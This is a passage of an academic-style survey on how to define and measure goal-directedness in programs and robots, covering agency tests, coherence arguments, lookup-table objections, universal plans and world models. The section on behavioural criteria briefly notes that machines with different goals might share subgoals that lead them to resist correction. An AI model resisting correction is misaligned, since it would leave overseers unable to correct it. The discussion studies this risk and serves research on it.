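0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. If we move the cheese so that q = 0.1, left becomes the better choice. The same happens if we leave the cheese alone and make the floor so slippery that p = 0.25. If we make both changes, right is better again.

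A mouse that changes its choice in these ways is responding to what its actions lead to. It needs a chance to learn about the changes, for instance through repeated trials. We can also separate what the mouse ultimately wants from what it wants only as a means. If we deliver the cheese wherever the mouse ends up, it should stop caring how slippery the floor is, which would show that it wanted to be in a particular square only to get the cheese.

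To apply the test to a thermostat, we replace the heater with a device that cools. The thermostat still switches the device on whenever the reading is below 20. In the heated room from earlier, with an outdoor temperature of 5 degrees, the device runs continuously and the room settles at 5 − 20 = −15 degrees, which is colder than it would be with no thermostat. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known that the device would cool, they would have made the thermostat switch it on when the room was too warm, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

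| System | What happens if its actions have different effects | Agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Rock that happens to block a pipe | It stays the same | No |
| Mouse that learns from repeated trials | It makes a different choice | Yes |
| Installed thermostat | It follows the same rule | No |
| Thermostat with its design process | The designers choose a different rule | Yes |
| Trained program that no longer learns | It usually keeps the same policy | Usually not |
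| Reinforcement learning process | It produces a different policy | Yes |

Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. For the thermostat, this supports the view that the goal belongs to the makers, since they would have been the ones to adapt. The same reasoning applies to a rock that a plumber chose to fit a pipe. But the last row of the table shows that the process need not be a person with intentions. A training program can adapt a policy to new conditions even if nobody foresaw them.

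A program can also pass the test after its makers have finished with it. Suppose the robot is in cell 3, the lamp is in cell 5, and someone reverses the motors so that the command to step right moves the robot left. The reflex program then pushes against the left-hand wall, and we cannot give it information about the change. If we correct the planning program's map to show what each command now does, it commands two steps left and reaches the lamp without anyone rewriting its rules.

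A program that fails the test can still be reliable in normal conditions. Suppose it is 12 degrees outside and the heater loses half its power, so that it adds 1 degree per step instead of 2. The thermostat follows the same rule and still keeps the room within about a degree of 20, but the heater runs a little over three quarters of the time instead of about 40%. The thermostat fails only when the change is too large for its rule to handle, such as when the heater starts cooling the room.

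The result also depends on which variables we include. If we record the mouse's position but leave out the cheese, the method will label the position as what the mouse wants. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on this choice. Whether a thermostat is an agent similarly depends on whether we treat its designers as part of the system.

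## Whether every program pursues some goal

If we can choose any goal after seeing what a program does, we can always find one that the program achieves perfectly. If that were enough to show that a program pursues a goal, every program would pursue one, including the fixed-sequence program that walks straight past the lamp. To avoid this result, we need a reason to accept some attributed goals and reject others.

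### A utility function that fits any program

For any program that always acts in the same way after the same inputs, we can define a utility function that scores each action:

U(h, a) = 1 if the program takes action a after the history of inputs h, and 0 otherwise.

The program then gets 1 at every step, so no other program can do better. Suppose the lamp is in cell 3 of the corridor and a run lasts five steps. The table compares the scores of the fixed-sequence program and a robot that stops at the lamp.

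| Robot | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-sequence | right: 1 | right: 1 | right: 1 | right: 1 | stay: 1 | 5 |
| Stops at the lamp | right: 1 | right: 1 | stay: 0 | stay: 0 | stay: 1 | 3 |

Under U, stopping at the lamp is a mistake. In some environments, a program could score on more steps by departing from the pattern once, if that made the run last longer. We can prevent this by adding a rule that a program scores nothing after its first departure.

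The method always works because we copy the program's policy into the utility function U. For the same reason, U is a trivial goal attribution that gives us no new information. To find out which action has the highest utility when the lamp is in cell 1, we have to look up what the program does in that case.

### The twitching robot

The problem matters to people who want to predict what very capable machines would do. Some of them have relied on coherence arguments, according to which anyone who chooses inconsistently will sometimes end up worse off than they needed to be. In the best-known theorem of this kind, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. This may seem to imply that a highly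 intelligent machine, which would presumably be consistent, must also have goals.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that we can describe any system as maximising some utility function, whatever it does, so such a description doesn't show that the system has a goal. Fernandez summarises this reasoning in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*.

Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches. It could just be a random number generator connected to some motors. It isn't trying to twitch as much as possible, since a robot with that goal might protect its power supply or collect spare parts. After watching it, we can still write a utility function that gives 1 to exactly the twitches it made. If the robot breaks down and stops moving, the function also gives 1 to breaking down at that moment.

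Shah concludes that anyone who expects intelligent machines to pursue goals needs a further reason, such as that people will want to build them that way. He doesn't deny that such reasons exist. He also thinks that a program with an explicitly written utility function would usually behave in a goal-directed way, because the function would have to be fairly simple. But he allows for exceptions, and his earlier essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* mentions an agent that searches through its possible actions and selects those that begin with "A".

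Fernandez agrees that every object perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to whatever the object actually causes. He adds that modelling an object this way isn't always a good idea, and that when it is, the object's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the modeller. We then need to know what makes such a model good.

### Pressure towards consistent goals

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, accepts in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that coherence excludes no behaviour. But in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also from AI Impacts, Grace (2021) argues that coherence still creates a pressure towards pursuing goals. She starts from the principle that you do best by assigning consistent numerical values to whatever you care about and maximising the expected total.

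Such a pressure might work as follows in the corridor. Suppose a robot prefers cell 2 to cell 1, cell 3 to cell 2, and cell 1 to cell 3. It keeps walking from cell 1 to cell 3 and back, which takes four steps each time. If each step uses 1% of its battery, a full battery is empty after 25 rounds. A robot that also cared about its battery, and could revise its preferences, would do better to drop one of them. If it stopped preferring cell 1 to cell 3, for example, it would go to cell 3 and stay there, which looks much more like pursuing a goal.

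This pressure acts only on a program that already has preferences, and the fixed-sequence program has none to revise. Shah accepts that the argument works if we assume that a program has preferences and that they probably concern simple things, but he points out that this assumes goal-directedness from the start.

One could also say that the circling robot is consistent because it values going in circles. Defenders of coherence arguments reply that training would eliminate such a preference. If people train robots by grading where they end up, a robot that wastes its battery on the way will get poor grades. That seems right, but it relies on a fact about how people train robots, which is the kind of further reason Shah asks for.

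### Goals and beliefs for every program

McGregor and colleagues prove a more general result that covers a program's beliefs as well as its goals. They describe a program only by its outward behaviour and call this description a transducer. A transducer gives a probability for each possible next action. After it acts and receives an input, it becomes another transducer, which gives the probabilities for the following step. For example, after one step the fixed-sequence program becomes a program that steps right three times and stops.

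The observer then imagines an environment that responds to the program's actions with sensor readings and, at some steps, produces a signal of success that the program doesn't receive. If no other program would have a higher probability of at least one success, we may describe the program as believing it is in this environment and trying to succeed there. The imagined environment doesn't have to resemble the real one.

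Every program is optimal in some imagined environment. In an environment where success is impossible, all programs have a zero probability of success, so none does better than another. We can therefore describe a robot that moves at random as believing that nothing it does makes any difference.

Such an environment fits all programs equally well. An environment in which only one program is optimal would be more informative. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, show how to construct one for any deterministic program, meaning one that always acts the same way after the same history. The environment produces random sensor readings and gives a 3/4 chance of success at each step, as long as every action so far matches what the given program would have done. After the first mismatch, success never occurs again.

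The fixed-sequence program never departs from its pattern, so its probability of succeeding at least once approaches 1 as the run continues. A robot that stops at the third step has only three chances to succeed, because its departure takes effect from the fourth step. Its probability of success is 1 − (1/4)³ = 63/64, which is slightly lower.

A program that acts at random can't be the only optimal program in any environment. Suppose a robot tosses a coin to decide whether to go left or right. Its probability of success is the average of the probabilities for a robot that goes left and a robot that goes right. At least one of those robots does at least as well as the average, so the coin-tossing robot can't be the only optimal one. A program can therefore be the only optimal one for some goal and set of beliefs exactly when it is deterministic.

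This is not the distinction we were looking for, because it groups the fixed-sequence program with the planning program. It also separates both from a reflex program that takes occasional random steps, even though that program can get past the crate and reach the lamp.

McGregor and colleagues say their work calls into question whether one can distinguish agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues attempt to with their Bayesian comparison of agents and devices. But that comparison uses particular weighted lists of goals and devices, whereas the theorem allows any environment. The theorem shows that the comparison's result depends heavily on the lists and weights, but it doesn't rule out that some choices are better than others. This troubles Russell and Norvig less, because in *Intelligent Agents* they call the notion of an agent a tool for analysing systems, not for dividing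 the world into agents and non-agents.

The theorem also assumes that programs have unlimited memory. McGregor and colleagues discuss a version of the absent-minded driver problem. In a simple form of it, a driver must take the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether the first has gone by. A driver who follows a fixed rule either leaves at the first exit or misses both. A driver who takes each exit with probability 1/2 leaves at the second with probability 1/4, which is the best possible without memory. A random policy can therefore be uniquely optimal among programs with no memory. McGregor and colleagues' theory can't yet explain why some goals and beliefs describe a program better than others, but they suspect that limits such as a lack of memory will help to explain it.

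### Restricting which goals count

To exclude U, we should require the goal to be much shorter than the shortest description of the program. A limit on the goal's length alone would exclude U only for complicated policies. In the corridor, there are 363 possible histories and five possible actions, so a table of a policy takes up to 363 × log₂ 5, or about 843 bits. For a complicated policy, U is about as long as the table, while "be at the lamp" takes only a few words. But the fixed-sequence program is short, and so is its version of U, which is to step right four times and then stay.

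*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes a measure of this kind by Vanessa Kosoy. For each possible goal, the measure takes the length of the shortest program that achieves the goal at least as well as the program being scored. It then subtracts the length of the goal's description, including its assumptions about the environment. The program's score is the largest difference across all goals.

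U gives a difference of about zero at most, because anyone who has U can recover the program by always choosing the action that scores 1. The reflex program would probably get a low score too, since its three rules are not much longer than "be at the lamp". Nobody can calculate the measure in practice, because it requires a search through every possible goal and every machine for describing goals. The result can also depend on the choice of machine, or language. A language could have a single word for U, which could change the result in an example as small as the corridor.

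Alternatively, we can list the candidate goals before the program runs, so that they can't be copied from its behaviour. If the goal is to be at the lamp, the fixed-sequence program fails unless the lamp is in cell 5. But the list can omit the goal the program is really pursuing, or include one that it would reach whatever it did. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine replacing the cheese in a mouse's maze with a black hole, which the mouse will fall into whichever way it goes, so any behaviour is optimal for reaching it. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, a measure from MacDermott and colleagues, doesn't count results that a system can't affect. This may exclude the black hole, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that it depends on how we model the mouse's choices.

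### Sparse rewards

Xu and Rivera instead try restricting rewards to those that are close to zero almost everywhere. U gives a reward at every step, while "be at the lamp" gives one in only one cell. A sparse reward is simple in that it takes few numbers to specify, and a program may have to look many steps ahead to get it.

They generate policies by three methods:

- choose an action for each state at random
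- give every move between states a random reward, then find a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for those rewards
- do the same, but with rewards for only a few of the moves

A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these methods. A policy that is four times as likely to result from sparse rewards as from random choices of action scores 4. These probabilities are hard to calculate directly, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which method produced a policy. When each method supplies half the examples and the classifier gives the sparse method a probability p, the score is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

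Xu and Rivera tested this on 10,000 simulated worlds, each with 10 states and 4 actions. An action had the same result every time it was taken in a given state, and the program could always stay where it was. Policies based on rewards tended to stay in place less often than random ones and to pass through states with more exits, and classifiers could use these features to tell the two kinds apart. But the classifiers could not adequately separate policies based on sparse rewards from those based on rewards for every move.

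The restriction also seems to exclude very little in a world without much structure. When the results of actions were random, the optimal policies for 10,000 reward functions were spread almost evenly over all possible policies. The most common policy came up no more than three times. Making the rewards sparser did not make the policies more alike.

Another test used a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger and delivers them to a destination. The classifiers learned to distinguish policies trained on sparse rewards from policies trained on dense ones. Xu and Rivera then gave them policies trained on the taxi's normal task, which has a fairly sparse reward. The classifiers rated these policies as products of dense rewards, no matter how long they had been trained. Xu and Rivera suggest this is because the taxi can earn its main reward only once, while the other policies could loop and earn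 theirs repeatedly. They consider these tests inconclusive. The classifiers do not yet measure what we want, since they failed to detect the taxi's goal of delivering its passenger.

They had more success with Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. They trained versions of it on maths problems, correcting its predictions for one token (a word or part of a word), ten tokens, or every token in each text. A classifier then used the models' internal activity to rank the versions correctly by how sparse the training signal was, even when the models had trained on a different set of problems. This shows that a classifier can detect sparsity, but we have no independent evidence that the models trained on fewer tokens pursued goals more.

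### Changing the conditions

Another reply is that a program must achieve its goal when conditions change. This requirement alone doesn't exclude U, because U already covers every possible history of inputs. McGregor and colleagues likewise assume that the observer knows how the program would respond to any inputs. The reply works only if we also require, as before, that a goal be a condition on the environment and not on the robot's own actions.

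We can try to find a goal of this kind for the fixed-sequence program. In each row of the table, the robot could have gone somewhere else if it had kept moving, so any goal it is pursuing about where it ends up must include the cell where it stopped. A and C are the two ends of the side passage.

| Conditions | Where the robot stops | Cells the goal must now include |
|---|---|---|
| Clear corridor | 5 | 5 |
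| Crate in cell 3 | 2 | 2, 5 |
| Wheels slip once | 4 | 2, 4, 5 |
| Wheels slip twice | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Robot starts in A | C | 2, 3, 4, 5, C |

Further slips and other starting cells would add the remaining cells to the goal. The goal would then allow the robot to be anywhere, so attributing it would be trivial. By contrast, the goal "be at the lamp" excludes every cell but one, and it still fits the reflex program when the lamp moves or the wheels slip.

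Every program therefore pursues some goal only if we place no restrictions on what counts as one. If a goal must concern the environment, hold over a stated range of conditions, and exclude some results the program could have brought about, the fixed-sequence program has no goal about where it ends up.

### Whether goal-directedness is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard think that no method will measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a high score shows that a formal model fits a system well but doesn't reveal a property the system has independently of the model.

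The main argument is that a goal can always be made more specific. A tennis player might want to win a match, or to win it in under a certain time. A mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and might want it now or later. Adding a condition to any goal produces another goal, and it is hard to say in general which of the two a system is pursuing.

They also argue that the usual models leave out other agents. If a mouse sees another mouse walking away from the smell of cheese, it has to work out whether the other mouse is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The best move then depends on what each mouse thinks the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

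Looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter either, according to Rajcic and Søgaard, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. A goal may also depend partly on the system's surroundings. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for cheese might only be aware of looking for something yellow.

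The experiment is weak evidence about goals, since the networks only sorted data points into groups and had no environment to act in. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure may be due to the kind of classifier they used. The argument about specificity is stronger, but it shows only that behaviour never narrows a program's goal to a single exact description. We can still distinguish wanting to win from wanting to win within an hour by seeing whether the player keeps trying after the hour is up. Once we specify the conditions, whether the robot reaches the lamp in all of them doesn't depend on who is watching.

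Testing a program in changed conditions therefore holds up best against their criticism. They recommend simulations that show how behaviour develops under varying constraints, and looking for features such as persistence without first deciding what the system's goal is. They also accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. Researchers can therefore still use a list of candidate goals, provided that they take a low score to mean only that the program is pursuing nothing on the list. They can also still prefer short goals, as long as they say which language they are using. The restriction to sparse rewards is harder to defend, because its classifiers learn from examples that researchers have labelled as more or less goal-directed, and the dispute is about whether those labels are right.

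## Whether stored responses can replace working out what to do

Testing a program under different conditions can't show whether it plans or uses a table that already has an entry for each of those conditions. The table returns the stored action for its inputs without searching or predicting anything. If a planning program always acts the same way after the same inputs and runs for a limited time, a large enough table could reproduce its behavior exactly. Philosophers disagree about whether such a table, which engineers dispute could ever fit in a machine, would also pursue the goal.

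In the corridor, a policy table needed 363 entries when runs lasted up to five steps. The detour around the crate takes six, which raises the number of possible histories to 1,092. The table needs up to 9 × 128 × 1,092 = 1,257,984 entries if it must also cover nine goals ("be at the lamp" and each of the eight cells) and all 2⁷ = 128 arrangements of crates in the seven cells where the robot doesn't start. With those entries, it passes all three corridor tests, including the one with a new goal. Adding one cell to the building adds one line to the planning program's map but more than doubles the size of the table.

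### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) describes a table of this kind for conversation to refute the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. English has a finite number of words, so someone could type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers selecting every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would.

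When someone types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person then types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can keep this up for an hour, whatever the person types. Yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

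This conclusion is narrower than Searle's, which applies to every program. Block allows that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have intelligence of its own, even though people built it. He objects to crediting a machine with intelligence when it only repeats what people have already worked out. Similarly, someone could play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and we would learn nothing about that person's ability.

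The same argument applies to goals. The table sends the robot up from cell 2 because someone already considered a crate in cell 3 and stored "up" for that case. The planning program finds the detour even if its author never thought of it. If pursuing a goal requires a program to work out for itself how to reach it, the planning program pursues the goal and the table doesn't. The two are equal if the test is only which goal best predicts their behaviour, or whether sensor input corrects their course.

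The two are harder to separate when the planning program fills in the table itself. Suppose it saves every route it finds and reuses the route when the same inputs recur. After enough runs, it never needs to search. It would be odd to say that the program has gradually stopped pursuing the lamp when it still goes to the same places for the same inputs. One could count its earlier searches as part of pursuing the goal, like the work of Kaelbling's compiler, but then a table that somebody else's planner filled in should qualify too.

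*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. An observer could discover at least one limit in that behaviour, because the machine runs out of strings after an hour. Block answers a similar objection by pointing out that people have limits too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years.

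### Behavioural and structural criteria

The case for judging goal-directedness by behaviour alone is largely practical. According to *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, we care about a range of possible behaviours, some of which are worrying. For example, machines with very different goals might adopt some of the same subgoals, which could lead them to resist correction. Even a definition based on internal structure would have to include some claim about how a system with that structure behaves. Defenders of this position also argue that a machine's safety and usefulness depend only on what it does. If two machines would do the same things in all circumstances, calling one more goal-directed wouldn't help us predict its safety or usefulness.

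Critics reply that the conclusion doesn't follow, because a goal may be a cause of behaviour, as in the accounts Rajcic and Søgaard describe. Whether a bridge falls down depends on how it moves, but engineers still want to know about cracks in the steel. Some critics add that the concept has to apply to people as well as machines. If we want machines to do what people want, we need to know what it is for a person to want something, and it is less obvious that behaviour alone determines this.

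Nobody observes a program in all circumstances, so knowing how it works inside helps us predict what it will do in conditions we haven't tried. If we know that the robot searches a map, we can predict that it will use a second side passage once someone adds it to the map. If we know that it uses a table instead, we have to check whether anyone wrote an entry for that passage.

A defender of the behavioural criterion can accept all this and say that internal structure is good evidence about behaviour but not part of what goal-directedness is. The two sides then disagree little about real programs. They still disagree about a program and a table of stored responses that match in every possible case, but some critics think such pairs are too unlike anything we will encounter to influence our everyday concepts.

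Block's estimate of the number of strings supports these critics. He arbitrarily assumes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible to refute a claim about the concept of intelligence. That seems fair, but someone building a robot needs a table that can physically exist.

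### Universal plans

In the late 1980s, several researchers proposed giving robots something close to such a table. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) introduced a planner that receives only a goal condition, with no fixed starting state. The planner can't predict how events will unfold, so its output, called a universal plan, specifies a reaction for each anticipated situation.

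If the corridor robot can sense which cell it is in, a universal plan for reaching cell 5 needs only eight entries: step right in cells 1 to 4, stay in cell 5, step right in A and B, and step down in C. Together, these entries give a route to cell 5 from every cell. *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations* describes such a plan as representing a set of plans, one for each state from which the goal is reachable.

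A planner works out the universal plan's stored responses in advance, using descriptions of the available actions. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) compares these responses to a cache, a store of results that a computer keeps to avoid recalculating them. The robot chooses responses faster on average but needs more space to store them.

### Ginsberg's counting argument

*Universal Planning* (Ginsberg, 1989) is a well-known criticism of the idea that stored responses can replace working out what to do, and it focuses on how much space those responses need. Ginsberg defines a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions that the robot can carry out immediately, so "think about what to do" does not count as an action. He then asks how large a circuit must be to carry out such a plan.

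Suppose the robot has n sensors that each read 0 or 1, and a possible actions. If the sensors are independent, there are 2^n situations. In each situation the robot may perform any combination of the actions, which gives 2^a choices. The number of universal plans is therefore

(2^a)^(2^n).

If the robot has one possible action, the plan only has to specify whether to take it. There are then 16 plans for two sensors, 256 for three and about 4.3 billion for five.

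Next, count the circuits. Each gate has two inputs and one output. The inputs can have four combinations of values, so there are 2⁴ = 16 types of gate. A circuit with g gates has 2g gate inputs and a connections to the robot's motors, and each of these can receive any one of g + n signals, from either a gate or a sensor. The number of different circuits is therefore at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a).

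Each circuit carries out only one plan. If there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans have no circuit. Taking logarithms with a = 1, the number of circuits reaches the number of plans only when

4g + (2g + 1) × log₂(g + n) ≥ 2^n.

Solving this for g gives the following sizes:

| Sensors | Situations | Gates for a typical plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 63 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 31,000 |
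| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 20 million |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 15 billion |

These sizes apply to nearly all plans. With 20 sensors, each extra gate multiplies the number of possible circuits by about 2³⁷, so circuits with 10 fewer gates than the formula requires can carry out fewer than one in 2³⁰⁰ of the plans.

Ginsberg points out that treating similar actions as the same, such as moving 1.5 inches and moving 1.6, doesn't save space in general. The table above already reduces the decision to whether to act at all, and the circuit still grows exponentially.

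Russell and Norvig reach similar conclusions in *Intelligent Agents* by counting the entries a table of stored responses would need. They estimate at least 10¹⁵⁰ for chess, while the observable universe contains fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. A single camera on an automated taxi supplies about 27 megabytes a second, and the number of entries for an hour's driving would have more than 200 billion digits. They add that even if a table were small enough to store, its designer would have no guidance about how to fill it in.

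### Why useful plans can be small

Ginsberg noticed that his argument also seems to count against planning programs. A computer running one is also a collection of gates, so it can't carry out a typical universal plan either. He still expects planning programs to work, because people solve such problems by figuring out what to do, and because the environment is fairly predictable.

His critics used the same point to defend stored responses. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) observes that an arbitrary function of the pixels in an image also needs an exponentially large circuit. Vision is still possible because the useful functions are highly structured.

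Ginsberg's test case was to stack nine labelled blocks so that they spell "fruitcake", a task with more than 9! = 362,880 possible situations. Chapman responded with Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of blocks it sees. He showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ possible configurations. Its decision-making circuit has only 152 gates.

Blockhead does this with a few visual markers, which are pointers to places in the image. The circuit can move a marker by a set distance, jump it to the next object in some direction, or drop it on a block with a given letter. To find the bottom of the stack to copy, it puts a marker on any block, moves the marker down to the table, and then jumps it right until there is nothing further right. It then finds another block with the same letter as the marked one, moves whatever is on top of that block to the table, and puts the block in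 place. It moves the first marker up one block and repeats these steps until the marker is over empty space.

The circuit ignores almost everything about the scene. When it clears a pile off a block, a huge number of configurations require the same action because it doesn't matter which blocks are in the pile. The markers also serve as a small memory, so Blockhead can respond differently to the same image at different times. Chapman's example therefore shows that a small program can do without search or a map of the blocks, but not that a small pure table can.

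Ginsberg would ask how much of the computation the sensors perform. Nilsson wrote a universal plan for the same problem, but he had to assume sensors that report how much of "fruitcake" the robot has built and which block it must move next. In the extreme case, a sensor could report "take action 1 now", and the plan would be trivial. Blockhead is less vulnerable to this criticism because most of its visual operations would be useful for other tasks. But Chapman's implementation read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation instead of working them out from pixels, so 152 gates is not the size of the whole system.

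Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, disputes the assumption that the sensors are independent. He calculates that if only w situations can occur, the size of an average plan grows in proportion to w/log w. His universal plans for stacking N blocks grew much more slowly than that, only as N³, although there are roughly N^N situations. Going from 9 blocks to 18 therefore multiplies the number of situations by about 10¹⁴ and the size of the plan by about 8.

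Schoppers attributes the difference to variables. A rule with variables, such as "if anything is on top of the block you need, move it", covers every pair of blocks, while a circuit without variables needs a separate condition for each pair.

These are good answers for stacking blocks, but they don't show how many other tasks have this much structure, and Ginsberg doubted that most do. Schoppers had motivated universal plans with the example of a baby who keeps knocking the blocks over. Ginsberg imagined fetching the second block several times and finding each time that the baby had moved the first. He might then carry both blocks together, or shut the baby in the bathroom for a while. The best choice depends on where the baby is and even on whose baby it is, which few designers would think to include in a plan.

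### Plans that cover only some situations

A robot might not need a correct response to everything. Pengi, a program by Chapman and his colleague Phil Agre, plays a video game and sometimes acts inappropriately. Ginsberg considers this approach reasonable for video games and for activities such as walking, where a quick response is worth an occasional mistake. He also accepts preparing for every reasonably likely event, but he objects to relying on such a program where further thought would improve the result, because it has no way to use the extra time.

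Nilsson's solution was to let one of the stored actions be "plan", so that the robot looks up its responses to familiar situations and works out what to do in the others. Kaelbling's Gapps programs can also call on a planner. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguishes this use of stored responses, which mainly saves the results of earlier planning, from plans that specify an action for every situation. Ginsberg still wanted evidence that robots would accumulate enough plans for compact storage to matter. He thought the main difficulty was deciding what to do when no stored plan applied.

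Chapman thought planning as then understood took so much computation, and stored reactions took so little account of the future, that the two would be useless even together. He accepted that many tasks require plans, but thought people use them loosely. A plan needs to specify what to do only where the right action isn't obvious, since an intelligent person can fill in the rest.

### The cost of planning at run time

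Planning avoids the enormous table but can take an enormous amount of time. Chapman had earlier proved that a very general form of planning is undecidable, which means that no program can determine for every problem whether a plan exists. This doesn't apply when the number of possible states is finite, as in the corridor, because an exhaustive search always ends, though it may take far too long.

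Jonsson and Backstrom (1996), in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, treat the choice between storing and searching as a choice between space and time. They consider problems described by true-or-false facts, with actions that change some of them. They call a universal plan complete, in the weakest sense, if it always leads to the goal when the goal is reachable. They call it small if its size grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, and fast if its running time does.

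A complete plan can easily be made either fast or small. A full table is fast, because the robot finds the right entry by checking each fact once, but the table has an entry for every state. The robot can instead run a planner before every step and carry out only the first action of the shortest plan. This needs little memory but may take exponential time.

The plan has to be the shortest one. Suppose the goal is to switch on a lamp, and there is also an unrelated fan. A planner might always propose toggling the fan and then switching on the lamp. Each plan would work if the robot carried it out to the end. But if the robot plans again after every step, it turns the fan on and off forever and never gets to the lamp. The corridor program also searches again after every step, but it avoids this problem because breadth-first search finds a shortest route.

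Jonsson and Backstrom prove that no universal plan can be small, fast and complete for every problem of this kind, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy is a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, and researchers widely believe it doesn't collapse.

The proof uses a puzzle with n switches, each of which the robot can set once, to either true or false. The puzzle also has a list of conditions, such as "switch 1 is true, or switch 4 is false, or switch 7 is true". The robot can tick off a condition when one of its parts holds, and the goal is to tick off every condition. No plan takes more than 8n³ + 2n steps, so a puzzle with 10 switches takes at most 8,020. The plans are fairly short, but settings that satisfy all the conditions at once are hard to find. A small, fast and complete universal plan would find them whenever they exist, for every list of conditions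 on n switches, and this would collapse the hierarchy.

The theorem covers any mechanism that chooses actions from states, so it limits planning programs as much as tables. It also applies to plans with variables like those Schoppers used. But it concerns the worst cases, and some kinds of problem are much easier. A program that can always find the shortest plan quickly can itself serve as a small, fast and complete universal plan. Blockhead's task is easy partly because Blockhead doesn't have to use the fewest moves. Jonsson and Backstrom report Selman's result that, under the same assumption about the hierarchy, some block-stacking goals have no small, fast universal plan that always uses the fewest moves.

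Which method is better therefore depends on the problem. Stored responses are useful when the robot has to react quickly and a few rules cover most situations, while planning is more useful when there are too many situations to prepare for and the robot has time to search. Jonsson and Backstrom expect universal plans to do well in rapidly changing surroundings, where the situation might change before a slow planner finishes.

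### Trained networks as compressed responses

A trained neural network also stores responses, but as numerical settings rather than a list. These settings also determine its response to new inputs. Suppose a network has a billion settings of 16 bits each, or 16 billion bits. A full table for 40 binary sensors and a single yes-or-no action takes 2⁴⁰ bits, nearly 70 times as many. The network can therefore carry out only a tiny fraction of the possible plans. If it responds well across all 40 sensors, it must be using regularities in the task.

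AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level without searching, shows how far stored responses can go. Ginsberg saw no reason to think that a universal plan for winning at chess would fit in a reasonable number of gates, partly because moving one piece by a square can change which move is best. The same is true of stones in Go. The network suggests that he was too pessimistic about approximate plans, which he thought suitable only for activities that need little thought. It doesn't refute his claim about winning plans, because it doesn't play perfectly.

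He also proposed that the activities that involve thinking are the ones we can do better by putting in more mental effort. By this standard, the network still differs from the complete AlphaGo program, which can examine more continuations if it has more time. The network gives the same assessment of a position however long it has.

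## Whether pursuing many goals requires a model of the world

The planning program relies on a map of the corridor, while the reflex program and trained networks have no explicit map. It may be possible for a program to pursue many goals without a world model, or any program that does so may contain one, even if nobody built it in.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that explicit models were unnecessary. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he proposed that the world is its own best model, so a robot can keep looking at its surroundings instead of storing a description of them. His robot Allen used sonar to avoid obstacles, wandered about, and headed for distant places that it detected. Herbert, another robot from his laboratory, roamed the offices collecting empty drink cans. But each robot did only a few things, and nobody could give it a new goal. The robots show that a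 machine can pursue a few fixed goals well without a model, but they leave open whether it could pursue many different goals that way.

Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that researchers use the term for learned simulators, video generators and much else, and that one can even regard a policy as containing a model implicitly. The strongest result on this question uses the implicit sense. It concerns whether someone could work out how the environment behaves from a program's choices alone, whatever is in its memory.

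### The good regulator theorem

An older argument, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), is that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. In their setup, a regulator responds to events in a system, and the event and the response together determine an outcome. They call the regulator successful if the entropy, or randomness, of the outcomes is as low as possible.

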